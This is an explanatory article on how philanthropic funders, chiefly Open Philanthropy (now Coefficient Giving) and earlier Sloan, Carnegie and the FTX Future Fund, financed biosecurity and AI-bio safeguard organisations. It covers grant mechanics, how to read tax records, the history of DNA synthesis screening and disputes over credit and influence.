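# Philanthropic funding of the nonprofits and evaluators that guard against AI-enabled biological weapons

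## What these organisations do, how grants reach them and why credit is disputed

An AI-bio safeguard is any measure meant to stop artificial intelligence from helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run some of these themselves, such as filters that make a chatbot refuse dangerous questions. Capability evaluations test what a model can do in areas of biology that a person could misuse. Synthesis screening comes later on the path to a weapon. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order check both the sequences and the customers for signs of danger.

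Histories of these measures usually credit nonprofits, whose researchers wrote the early studies, built the screening tools and designed many of the tests. Some critics say that a few donors funded nearly all of those nonprofits, so what looked like a field of independent experts was closer to one funder's programme. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both accounts rely on funding records, which are easy to misread.

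### The organisations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, runs a biological programme that brings governments, scientists and companies together to prevent catastrophic misuse of biology. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, grew out of that programme and develops standards and free tools for synthesis screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, studies epidemics and biological threats and advises governments on them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, works on British policy towards extreme risks, including those from AI and biology.

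RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica, is far older and larger than the rest and has long been funded mainly by government contracts. Its researchers have studied whether AI models help people plan biological attacks. As late as 2020, RAND had not relied on philanthropy for a major part of its revenue, according to the article *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*.

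SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was founded in 2022. Cause IQ's *Securebio*, a profile drawn from the group's tax filing for 2023, describes its free software for screening DNA orders and its project to detect new pathogens in wastewater. SecureBio also tests what AI models know about virology.

### Who recommends and who pays

The usual shorthand, "Open Philanthropy funded it", merges two organisations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, holds the money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, employs the staff who find, investigate and recommend grants. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, says the arrangement began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, and that Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. The OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation* notes that Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an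 interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS), Tuna explained that she and Moskovitz did not hire a research team inside their own foundation because they wanted one that other donors could use too.

Tuna is both president of Good Ventures and chair of Coefficient Giving. The foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation*, lists her as working one hour a week as its president, unpaid. Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.91 billion that year, nearly all of it in publicly traded securities. Good Ventures' approval of a recommendation is a separate legal act, but these ties make it hard to see as an outside check.

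Other donors now use the same staff. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The legal structure has also grown. Tuna formed a nonprofit called Open Philanthropy Advisors at the end of 2024, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, objects that the announcement of Coefficient Giving's new name did not acknowledge it. Coefficient Giving's account of its process now includes a grantmaking entity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc, which is probably the same nonprofit renamed.

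### One grant from start to finish

In November 2024 Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio $4,000,000 over three years. The public notice, *SecureBio — General Support*, describes the award in three sentences and includes neither the reasons for the grant nor any doubts about it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the general procedure in more detail.

An investigator first talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior staff. Renewals can skip this step if the new grant is not much larger than the old one. SecureBio's earlier three-year award was $1,420,937, so a grant nearly three times that size probably did not qualify for this exception.

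Next, the investigator asks what the group would do with grants of different sizes, what could go wrong and why the work would matter. The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments. On that timetable, work on the SecureBio grant would have begun around the middle of 2024.

The investigator then sends a longer case to a manager and to senior leadership, who decide within a week or two whether to give "conditional approval". Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants were eventually funded, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

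The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally does not pay grants itself, so it then sends a formal recommendation to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does the legal checks and transfers the money. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits other than universities. Good Ventures lists the SecureBio grant among its own awards, with the same month and amount.

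The last step is for SecureBio to record the grant in its accounts. Under American accounting rules, a charity that is unconditionally promised money over several years records the full amount as income at the start, even if the cash arrives later. Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC*, a profile also drawn from tax filings, gives total revenue of $7.3 million for 2024, up from $4.3 million in the 2023 filing. The increase is consistent with SecureBio recording a grant all at once, but the totals alone cannot prove it.

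After making a grant, Coefficient Giving does not require written reports by default. The investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, and opens a new investigation if the grant comes up for renewal.

### Kinds of money

The type of grant matters to the dispute over credit because it affects who chose the work. The $4 million SecureBio grant was general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its activities. Three months later, in February 2025, SecureBio won $3,430,000 restricted to its wastewater project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, so it cannot spend that money on testing AI models. General support also makes AI-bio spending hard to total, because counting the whole $4 million overstates the sum and leaving it out understates it.

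RAND received something in between. Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $14,000,000 for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and Matheny designated it for biosecurity. Although the choice was formally his, it was probably expected, because Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended the gift and Open Philanthropy classed it as a biosecurity grant. Matheny divided a smaller discretionary gift, of $2.5 million in May 2025, among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

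Contract income is payment for a service, such as an AI company paying for a test of its model. The customer chooses the question and receives a product. American tax filings list these fees under "program services", separately from gifts. SecureBio had only $18,529 in that category in 2023.

In-kind support is the hardest to see. An AI company may give a research group computing credits or free use of a model. The credits cost the company less than their list price, and the group might never have bought them. Under the instructions for American tax filings, charities should exclude donated services from their contributions, so free computing may not appear in their reported income.

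### What the public records contain

Coefficient Giving's grants database typically lists each grant's recipient, purpose, amount and date. It records awards, not payments, and deliberately omits some grants. In its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving promises to publish "many" grants, with exceptions where publicity could create safety risks. Those exceptions could plausibly cover work on biological weapons, so totals from the database are best read as minimums. The entries also do not divide general support by subject. For example, Open Philanthropy listed $5,119,246 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience under biosecurity, though the centre also works on AI.

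American nonprofits above a modest size file a Form 990 with the tax authorities each year. Private foundations file a version called the 990-PF, which lists each grant they paid, so a funder's return is a good way to check its announcements. For example, Good Ventures paid SecureBio the full $1,420,937 in the year to June 2023, although Open Philanthropy had described that award as running over three years.

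But the descriptions in these returns are very short. Good Ventures made four payments to RAND in the same year, totalling about $26.7 million, and labelled every one "general support", with no mention of biology or AI. It also reported $3,908,161 to Johns Hopkins University for "educational degree programs", a description that neither ties the money to the Center for Health Security nor rules out a link. The listed recipient is also sometimes different from the organisation the money was meant for. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy panel, appears in the return under the Hudson Institute, the think tank that received its money. In a newer return, which Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation* reproduces in part, the commission's money went to the New Venture Fund.

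The tax returns are also slow to appear. Good Ventures signed its return for the year to June 2023 in May 2024. The filings listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* stop at June 2024, five months before the SecureBio award.

A public charity may withhold donors' names from the public copy of its own Form 990, so commercial services search funders' returns for the recipient instead. This method finds American foundations but misses companies, foreign donors and individuals. The services' totals also differ. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists $4.6 million from eight funders in 2023 and 2024, while Kindora lists $3 million from five.

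The table sets Open Philanthropy's four awards to SecureBio beside the payments that Grantable found.

| Award to SecureBio | Open Philanthropy's database | Payments by Good Ventures in Grantable |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity research, three years | $1,420,937 | $1,420,937 (2023) |
| Pathogen early warning | $570,000 | $507,000 (2024) |
| General support, three years | $4,000,000 | none yet |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3,430,000 | none yet |

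The total is about $9.4 million in the database and about $1.9 million in the tax filings. Neither figure is wrong, and most of the gap arises because the two largest awards came after the filings that Grantable covers. It is harder to explain why the early-warning grant is listed as both $570,000 and $507,000. Somebody seems to have swapped two digits, but the smaller figure could also be a part payment.

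British charities that are also companies report to both the Charity Commission and Companies House. Their accounts separate restricted from unrestricted funds and describe related bodies, but need not name most donors. Effective Ventures is a British charity that has housed projects of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. It stopped controlling its American sister charity in December 2022, and its accounts no longer include the sister's finances (Effective Ventures, 2025). A reader now needs filings from both countries to follow a donation through the two charities.

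Grantees' donor lists can include donors that the tax records miss, such as governments, companies and foreign foundations. But grantees publish these lists voluntarily, often without sums or dates, and can leave out anyone who asks for anonymity.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Multi-year awards cause most of the double counting. A 990-PF lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. In the return for the year to June 2023, the first list shows $666,667 for RAND and the second shows $1,333,333, which together look like a single $2 million award split into three equal payments. Later returns should list the other two payments as paid. Anyone who adds both lists across several years will count those two payments twice, and a third time if they also add the original award from Open Philanthropy's database. The sums are substantial. Besides the $26.7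 million it had paid RAND, Good Ventures reported another $23.8 million for future payment.

The $4 million for SecureBio may also be arriving in instalments. Kindora's extract from the newer Good Ventures return shows about fifty of the largest payments, down to $1,490,000, and SecureBio is not among them. Kindora dates the return to 2026, but a payment for a winter 2024–25 research cohort suggests that it covers the year to June 2025, when the SecureBio grant began. A single $4 million payment would have appeared near the top of the list, but one of three equal instalments, $1,333,333, would have fallen just below the cut-off. Instalments are therefore the most likely explanation, though the money could also have come from a different payer or in a different year.

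Amendments cause errors that are harder to notice. A funder may add money to a grant by raising the figure in the old entry, so a researcher who saved the old figure and later adds the new one counts the original sum twice. The two funders' lists also differ in places. For Global Shield, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, Good Ventures lists $2,170,000 and Open Philanthropy lists $2,320,000. The extra $150,000 could be a later addition, a correction or another donor's share. Recipients can also return money. Good Ventures recorded the return of $2,202,899 from earlier years' grants in the year to June 2023, but its list of new payments does not show which recipients returned it.

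Regranters, which collect money from donors and pass it on, can hide a donor or make one gift look like two. In the same year Good Ventures paid about $10.8 million to Effective Ventures and its American sister organisation for two funds that make their own grants. That sum is easy to get wrong because the return lists the American sister under both its old name, Centre for Effective Altruism USA, and its new one. Grantable shows that the American sister gave SecureBio $60,000 in 2023. Adding that grant to the money Good Ventures paid into the funds may count some dollars twice, but counting only Good Ventures' direct grants to SecureBio may miss some of its money. Once gifts from several donors are mixed in one account, the filings do not show whose $60,000 it was.

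Donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants from an account that a sponsoring charity legally owns, raise the same difficulty. SecureBio received $40,000 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays some grants for Coefficient Giving but also serves many unrelated donors. The filing lists only the foundation, not the original donor.

### Rival answers to the question of credit

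The dispute over credit is about who was the originating actor, the person or body without whose initiative a safeguard would not have come about when and as it did. Donors have a serious claim. Tuna argues in the Stanford PACS interview that governments must justify decisions to voters and companies to shareholders, while philanthropy can back unproven work early. Companies have strong commercial reasons to speed up AI and no comparable reason to make its use safe, she says, and Coefficient Giving has tried to fill that gap, partly by paying for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. She gives much of the credit to the grantmakers she trusted, so it is unclear whether the initiative came from the donors or from the grantmakers who advised them.

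Critics can accept nearly all of that and still object to the donors' influence. If a few donors decided which groups could grow, they also helped decide which dangers got attention and which experts governments heard from. On this view, the donors deserve blame as well as credit, and agreement among the nonprofits they fund may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Defenders of the nonprofits reply that scientists and policy researchers saw the dangers, wrote the software and designed the tests, and that general support left them free to choose what to do next. In their view, a funder that picks a capable group and leaves it alone deserves credit for good judgement, but not for what the group goes on to invent.

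Others credit companies and governments instead, because many of these ideas had little effect until DNA companies adopted screening, AI companies opened their models to testers, and governments wrote rules or guidance. Some would refuse to name a single originator, since a safeguard can need a researcher's idea, a donor's money and a company's consent.

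## How Open Philanthropy became the main backer of work on catastrophic pandemics, 2001 to 2022

American donors paid for work to guard against biological weapons for more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began doing so, and synthesis screening took shape during those years. Most of these donors had left the field by 2011, but some of the credit for today's safeguards belongs to them rather than to Open Philanthropy.

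### The first donors

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, made the largest pledge. On 8 January 2001 he and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, launched NTI, and Turner promised it $50 million a year for five years, according to UPI's *Ted Turner funds Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2001). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Pledges of $250-Million Made to Charitable Causes; Other Big Gifts* (2001) lists the pledge as a single sum of $250 million. Turner may eventually have paid a different amount. NTI also worked on nuclear and chemical weapons, so only part of the money can count as biosecurity funding.

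The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in New York spent less, but its programme was devoted to biosecurity. It puts the total at $44.1 million between 2000 and 2010. Sloan funded a centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It also funded Interpol's training of police forces and the Fink report of 2004, in which a committee of the US National Academies proposed ways to keep biological research from helping weapon-makers. Paula Olsiewski, Sloan's programme director, told GiveWell that the foundation studied the field and then invited proposals from a small number of people and organisations (*A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*).

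Sloan also links its programme to a rise of more than 2,000 per cent in federal biodefence spending over the decade. But the anthrax letters sent to politicians and newsrooms in the autumn of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, surely did more to increase that spending than any foundation could.

Carnegie Corporation of New York had a smaller programme. Its *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* (2009) gives a total of over $11.5 million since 2000. Nunn, then a Carnegie trustee, had pressed the foundation to take up the subject before NTI existed. Its first grants supported groups that wanted to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no way to check compliance. After the United States refused to support the inspection plan in 2001, Carnegie turned to bringing biologists and security experts together, through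 seminars at MIT and Princeton and a ten-day summer course in San Diego that participants called "biological boot camp".

The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago announced its nuclear and biological grants together, which makes its biological funding hard to measure. *MacArthur Invests $5.3 Million to Help Reduce Dangers* (2006) lists twelve grants "to reduce the dangers posed by nuclear and biological weapons", but only one description, for a $250,000 grant, mentions biological weapons. Between 2007 and 2009 the foundation gave another $500,000 to an international forum on biosecurity and biosafety standards. It also joined Carnegie in paying for fellowships that placed senior scientists in the State Department.

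### How DNA companies began to screen their orders

By the mid-2000s a scientist could type a DNA sequence into a company's website and receive the finished molecule six to eight weeks later. The sequences of smallpox and other dangerous viruses were already public, so a company could in principle have unknowingly sold someone the DNA to make one.

Sloan paid for a study of the problem, *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007). It counted at least 45 companies that could supply DNA as long as a gene or a genome, 24 of them in the United States. Its four authors worked for the J. Craig Venter Institute (a genetics laboratory), MIT and a Washington think tank. They spent 20 months on it, drawing on 14 other experts, three workshops and a large meeting of officials and specialists.

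Their report sets out what a government could require of companies that sell DNA. The government could require them to run every order through approved software that looks for dangerous sequences, to accept orders only from people verified by a biosafety officer at their institution, or to do both. It could also require them to keep records of customers and orders for later investigators. Other options covered people who make DNA themselves, for example by licensing the owners of synthesis machines. They scored each option on how well it would prevent an incident or help with the response, and on how much it would cost or slow down research. Instead of recommending any, they offered sample packages, from modest to aggressive, and left the choice to policymakers.

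ETC Group (2007), which campaigns on the social effects of new technology, was not satisfied by that restraint. It put Sloan's grant at half a million dollars and called the report "a partial consideration of governance". It objected that the authors had close ties to the science, had not properly consulted civil society, and had concentrated on terrorists and given too little attention to accidents.

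Carnegie funded work on the same subject at the University of California, Berkeley. A programme there began training students in synthetic biology and security policy in 2005 and published a white paper on what biologists could do without waiting for regulation. In April 2008 one of its leaders, Stephen Maurer, took part in a workshop in Munich where people from the gene synthesis industry discussed technical measures for biosecurity. "None of this ever would have happened without Carnegie's support," he told Carnegie Corporation of New York. The early history contains no more direct claim about who started this work, but Maurer was a grantee speaking in his funder's publication, and Sloan was also paying for work on the problem.

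In November 2009, the industry association linked to the Munich workshop adopted a code of conduct, and five of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a shared protocol. Consortium members agreed to check each order against a database of dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity and keep records. In October 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that asked all suppliers to do much the same. The guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs, the pairs of chemical letters used to measure DNA length.

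Olsiewski told GiveWell that the government wrote this guidance "partly because of the Sloan Foundation's work". That seems right, because the options in the Sloan report resemble what the companies adopted, but the companies also had commercial reasons to agree on a standard before a government imposed one or a rival undercut them by skipping the checks. Open Philanthropy deserves none of the credit that foundations, scientists, companies and officials share for the basic practice, because it had not yet made a biosecurity grant. Its later money could improve screening or spread it.

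### Why the first donors left

Sloan stopped this funding in 2010 because it supports subjects in ten-year cycles, apart from a few long-running programmes, and this cycle had ended.

Carnegie was winding down its grants by early 2009, though some ran until 2010. Stephen Del Rosso, speaking for the foundation, explained that major problems in peace and security are rarely solved, and that foundations more often meet their first objectives and then "move on with the expectation that other funders will come to the fore". MacArthur had also left by July 2013, but its reasons are less clear.

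Carnegie stated in its review that the danger had not passed. Olsiewski, Sloan's director, saw no sign that an attack was less likely in 2013 than in 2001. She blamed the shortage of money on politics, saying that the public demands action after an attack but loses interest after several quiet years.

Del Rosso's expectation also proved wrong. In the few years after Sloan and Carnegie left, the only private funder with a dedicated biosecurity programme that Open Philanthropy could find was the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011. The Gates Foundation supported some related work. The Rockefeller Foundation's $21 million programme on networks that track disease outbreaks ended in 2011.

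### Open Philanthropy's reasons for coming in

Open Philanthropy's interest began with a brief review in 2013, while it was still a project inside GiveWell. The review, *Biosecurity*, rested mainly on conversations with four people, including Olsiewski and Tom Inglesby, who directed the Pittsburgh centre that Sloan had underwritten. So Open Philanthropy learned about the field largely from people whom the earlier donors had employed or funded, and Inglesby's centre later became its largest biosecurity grantee. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was one of the two analysts who interviewed Olsiewski.

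According to the review, natural pandemics were probably the largest threat at the time, but engineered ones could overtake them. A strain like the 1918 flu, which killed about 50 million people, would spread much faster with modern air travel. But a laboratory could conceivably create something worse than any natural disease, because evolution does not select for the greatest possible harm. As the technology spread, misusing it would take less skill.

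Open Philanthropy saw a role for new donors even though the US government put about $5.6 billion into civilian biodefence in 2012, roughly a thousand times what Sloan had spent in an average year. Less than a tenth of the government's money went to programmes devoted only to biosecurity, and agencies do not usually pay outsiders to criticise their policies. Open Philanthropy therefore suspected that a new donor could do most good through advocacy, which might improve how the government spent its money.

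The staff called their own research "rather cursory". They knew of no systematic estimate of the risks, and their open questions included how far biological threats were a global catastrophic risk at all. Open Philanthropy still made biosecurity one of its priorities around 2015. Its staff then focused on what they came to call global catastrophic biological risks, meaning natural or deliberate biological events large enough to do lasting damage to civilisation. This aim was narrower than Sloan's, which had included air filters for large buildings and household emergency planning.

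In February 2017, Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* described Moskovitz and Tuna as "top new funders in the biosecurity space".

### The two Johns Hopkins grants

In January 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the Center for Health Security, which had recently moved from Pittsburgh to Johns Hopkins University. This grant did more than any other to establish Open Philanthropy as the main backer of work on catastrophic pandemics. It was the largest biosecurity grant Open Philanthropy had made, and the funder published an unusually full explanation of it.

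Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes the centre as the leading American think tank on the subject but reports less evidence that it influenced policy in recent years than around 2001. It attributes this partly to tight budgets and a loss of official interest, and partly to the centre's reliance on government grants and contracts. Senior staff spent much of their time raising and managing that money, and an organisation that depends on government contracts may hesitate to criticise the government.

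The new money was mostly unrestricted. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks and the rest to general health security. Open Philanthropy was content with that split because systems that detect outbreaks or distribute drugs help with both. In *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), the centre said it would also study how new technologies could reduce or increase the risks.

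The grant came to about $5.3 million a year, as much as the centre's entire previous budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to grow by only $2.7 million, to about $8 million, because part of the grant would cover existing costs. About $1.3 million a year would partly replace money that the Pittsburgh hospital system had been providing. Another $1.5 million a year would pay for staff time, so that researchers could stop taking on projects they considered less important. The rest would pay for new hires and new project costs. If the forecast was right, Open Philanthropy supplied about two thirds of the centre's budget during these years.

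This made the centre more independent of the government, and Open Philanthropy presented it as a gain in independence, but it also replaced one dominant source of money with another. The published list of risks does not mention that new dependence, though it does include the fact that the centre ranked catastrophic risks lower than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy was "not particularly concerned" about this difference because it planned to work with the centre on choosing projects. The centre made the final choice, but it had strong reasons to listen to a donor that provided two thirds of its budget.

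A second grant followed in September 2019, four months before the first was due to run out. Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated it because Jaime Yassif, who had handled the first, had left for another grantee, NTI. The money again covered three years of general work on biosecurity and catastrophic risks, and also paid for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, the centre's early-career fellowship. Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) lists the amount as $19,500,000, while Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists $20,192,755. Both figures refer to the same grant, and the larger one dates from July 2022, when Open Philanthropy updated its entry.

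| Funder and recipient | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie, all biological weapons grantees | 2000 to early 2009 | over $11.5 million | about $1.3 million |
| Sloan, all biosecurity grantees | 2000 to 2010 | $44.1 million | about $4.4 million |
| Open Philanthropy, Johns Hopkins centre only | three years from January 2017 | $16 million | $5.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy, Johns Hopkins centre only | three years from September 2019 | $20.2 million | $6.7 million |

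Before adjusting for inflation, Open Philanthropy's annual giving to one centre exceeded Sloan's to the whole field. Its share of the centre's budget after 2019 is harder to work out. Its $6.7 million would be more than four fifths of the $8 million budget forecast in 2017, but the centre had probably grown since that forecast, which would make the true share smaller.

### Lentzos's objection

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, had long distrusted famous donors' interest in her field. *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017) was her response to Gates's warning about bioterrorism in a speech at a Munich security conference. She thought that terrorists had neither the skill nor much desire to cause a pandemic, and that talk of them distracted from governments, which have run nearly all the serious biological weapons programmes in history.

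In April 2019 she criticised Open Philanthropy in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She wrote that biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and careless research as well as deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these dangers. Yet large grants to a few chosen organisations, she argued, were drawing much of the field's experienced staff into a "narrow, extremely unlikely, aspect of biosecurity risk". She feared that the change might be irreversible, because people hired and trained to study one danger will keep seeing it. She also objected that a private foundation does not answer to voters, and that Open Philanthropy had gained influence in international policy faster than scholars could study its effects.

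ETC Group had made a similar complaint about the Sloan report twelve years earlier. Both times, critics thought that a foundation had paid a small circle of experts to define the problem, and that the experts had chosen the most dramatic version of it. By 2019 the grants were larger, and researchers whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other private donors to try, whereas those whom Sloan turned down in 2005 could go to Carnegie.

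Lentzos could cite practical obstacles and the historical record as reasons to doubt that attacks were likely. She had argued in 2014 that popular accounts of synthetic biology made it sound much easier than it is. Building a virus from its published sequence takes skills that people learn slowly through laboratory work. Even specialists struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous, and turning one into a weapon that causes mass casualties is a further problem. The few terrorist groups that have tried biological weapons have mostly failed.

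Lentzos had less evidence that the money was distorting the field. She gave few concrete examples of harm and did not count the experts who had changed subject. Second-hand reports from the time describe other researchers as pleased to have a large new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed what was easiest to fund. The 2017 Johns Hopkins grant is better evidence. The centre had ranked catastrophic risks lower than its donor did, but it agreed to spend a third of its time on them and used part of the money to drop other work. This supports Lentzos's view that the donor was shaping researchers' priorities. It gives less support to her view that this did damage, because the centre itself considered the dropped projects less important and kept two thirds of its time for the broader subjects she wanted to protect.

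### The case for studying unlikely disasters

Open Philanthropy's defenders mostly accepted that the worst cases were improbable. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie granted that the chance of human extinction from biological weapons "may be extremely low" in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which they published in 2017, before Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy. They argued that because extinction would also prevent all future lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability could have great expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. They estimated that reducing the risk would cost between 10 cents and some tens of dollars for each year of life saved.

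A simplified example shows where such low figures come from. Suppose spending $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and humanity's future would otherwise contain 10 million billion years of human life. The expected saving is 10 billion life-years, at 10 cents each. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and give each another 40 years, the expected saving falls to 320,000 life-years, at about $3,100 each. That would still be a reasonable price by the standards of health spending in rich countries, but no longer an extraordinary one. It also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can check. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, each life-year would cost over $300,000.

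The case on this side rested partly on a moral premise, that future lives count about as much as present ones, and partly on rough guesses about probability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their estimate an initial attempt and warned against giving up ordinary health programmes, many of which also reduce the extreme risks. They pointed out that eradicating smallpox had cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives.

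Defenders also replied that the worst cases were neglected. On this view, Lentzos was wrong to treat the field's money and talent as fixed, because Open Philanthropy was paying for work that would not otherwise have existed. The early exits of Sloan, Carnegie and MacArthur are good evidence for this, and the 2012 spending data at least support the general point that little public money went to biosecurity alone. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, Ruhl argues that governments and traditional foundations went on neglecting the gravest biological threats even after Covid. The guide also quotes a former senior American policymaker, who said that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". Such testimony is some evidence of neglect, though the official is anonymous, the guide was written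 to persuade donors to give, and Ruhl later took a job at Open Philanthropy.

It is easier to add money to a field than to add experienced people. Johns Hopkins could use its grant to hire a communications director and a grants manager without drawing anyone away from other biosecurity work. But perhaps only a few dozen people had long experience of both biology and arms control, and any time they spent on extinction took time away from laboratory safety or the weapons treaty. Lentzos's worry is most convincing for that small group. Neither Lentzos nor Open Philanthropy produced the before-and-after survey of the field needed to establish how many of them shifted their focus.

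The two sides also had opposite ideas of independence, though both could be right about the same grant. Open Philanthropy thought private money would free experts to be candid with governments. Lentzos thought that governments, despite their faults, at least answer to citizens, and that international bodies should be wary of donors who answer to nobody.

### What Covid changed

In October 2019, a month after the second grant, the Johns Hopkins centre and two partners held Event 201, a rehearsal in New York for a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the exercise, which took place weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic began.

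Both sides of the argument could cite Covid as evidence. It killed millions of people but came nowhere near ending civilisation, so the decade's great biological disaster fell in the middle of the range of risks Lentzos had described. Countries most needed ordinary public health. But Covid also showed that governments can fail to prepare for a danger that experts have described to them in detail for years, which made it easier to believe that they were neglecting rarer and worse ones.

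Governments spent enormous sums on vaccines and treatment but did less to change how they prepared for the next pandemic. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan for future pandemics, but Congress funded little of it.

Philanthropy changed more, because a second large donor arrived after Covid. This mattered because before 2020 Open Philanthropy was nearly alone in funding this work, even among donors in the effective altruism movement, which had long listed engineered pandemics among its chief concerns. The Long-Term Future Fund, which regrants money from the movement's smaller donors, had by one count given about nineteen times as much to AI as to biosecurity.

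### The FTX Future Fund

That donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 28 February 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised in *Announcing the Future Fund* to make at least $100 million in grants and investments that year, and said that up to $1 billion was possible. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, so the field's second source of money may not have brought a very different point of view.

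The Future Fund made grants faster than Open Philanthropy, whose investigations usually take months. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. The fund reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Thirty of these, worth about $30 million, were for "biorisk and recovery from catastrophe".

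The fund's tables show that the money was more concentrated than this method suggests. The people with budgets made only 11 of the 30 biorisk awards, worth about $1 million in all. An open call for applications produced 16 more, worth about $12 million. The fund's staff chose the other three, which must have accounted for the remaining $17 million or so.

SecureBio, then a new group, won $1.2 million through the open call to hire key staff. It planned to work on screening all DNA orders, an early warning system for new pathogens and better protective equipment. Another award, of $175,000, let Braden Leach, a law graduate, work on biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. One of the people with grant budgets had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended him. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law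 firm.

If the fund had continued at this rate, it would have matched or overtaken Open Philanthropy's biosecurity spending within a year or two, and the field would have had two large private donors for the first time since Sloan and Carnegie.

### Who replaced the money

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Grantees still waiting for payment had to assume it would never come. Those who had received money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law can let a failed company's creditors recover gifts it made before it collapsed. Some groups set the money aside instead of spending it. Effective Ventures and its American sister charity later agreed to return about $27 million.

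The collapse is the closest the field has come to a test of its dependence on single donors. The main offer of help came from Open Philanthropy, which that same month invited applications from affected grantees in biosecurity, AI risk and effective altruism movement-building. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also offered quick grants. No large new foundation stepped in, whereas with a broad funder base, many foundations would each have taken on a few of the stranded projects.

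Open Philanthropy could not easily make up for the lost funding, because its available assets had already shrunk that year as technology shares fell. Within days of FTX's collapse, it paused most new commitments in these areas and said it would have to raise its standards because more projects were now competing for its money. Its grants therefore became harder to get, even for groups that had never dealt with FTX.

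FTX's failure threatened young organisations more than established ones. The Johns Hopkins centre had built its budget on multi-year grants from Open Philanthropy, and its only known FTX money was for one researcher's salary. SecureBio's $1.2 million from the Future Fund was large for a group in its first year. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy, about $1.4 million, may have been a rescue, but Good Ventures paid it in an accounting year that began four months before FTX failed, so it could already have been in preparation. By the middle of 2023, SecureBio had lost one of its two large backers and was relying on the other.

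## Who paid for the first studies of AI and biological weapons, 2023

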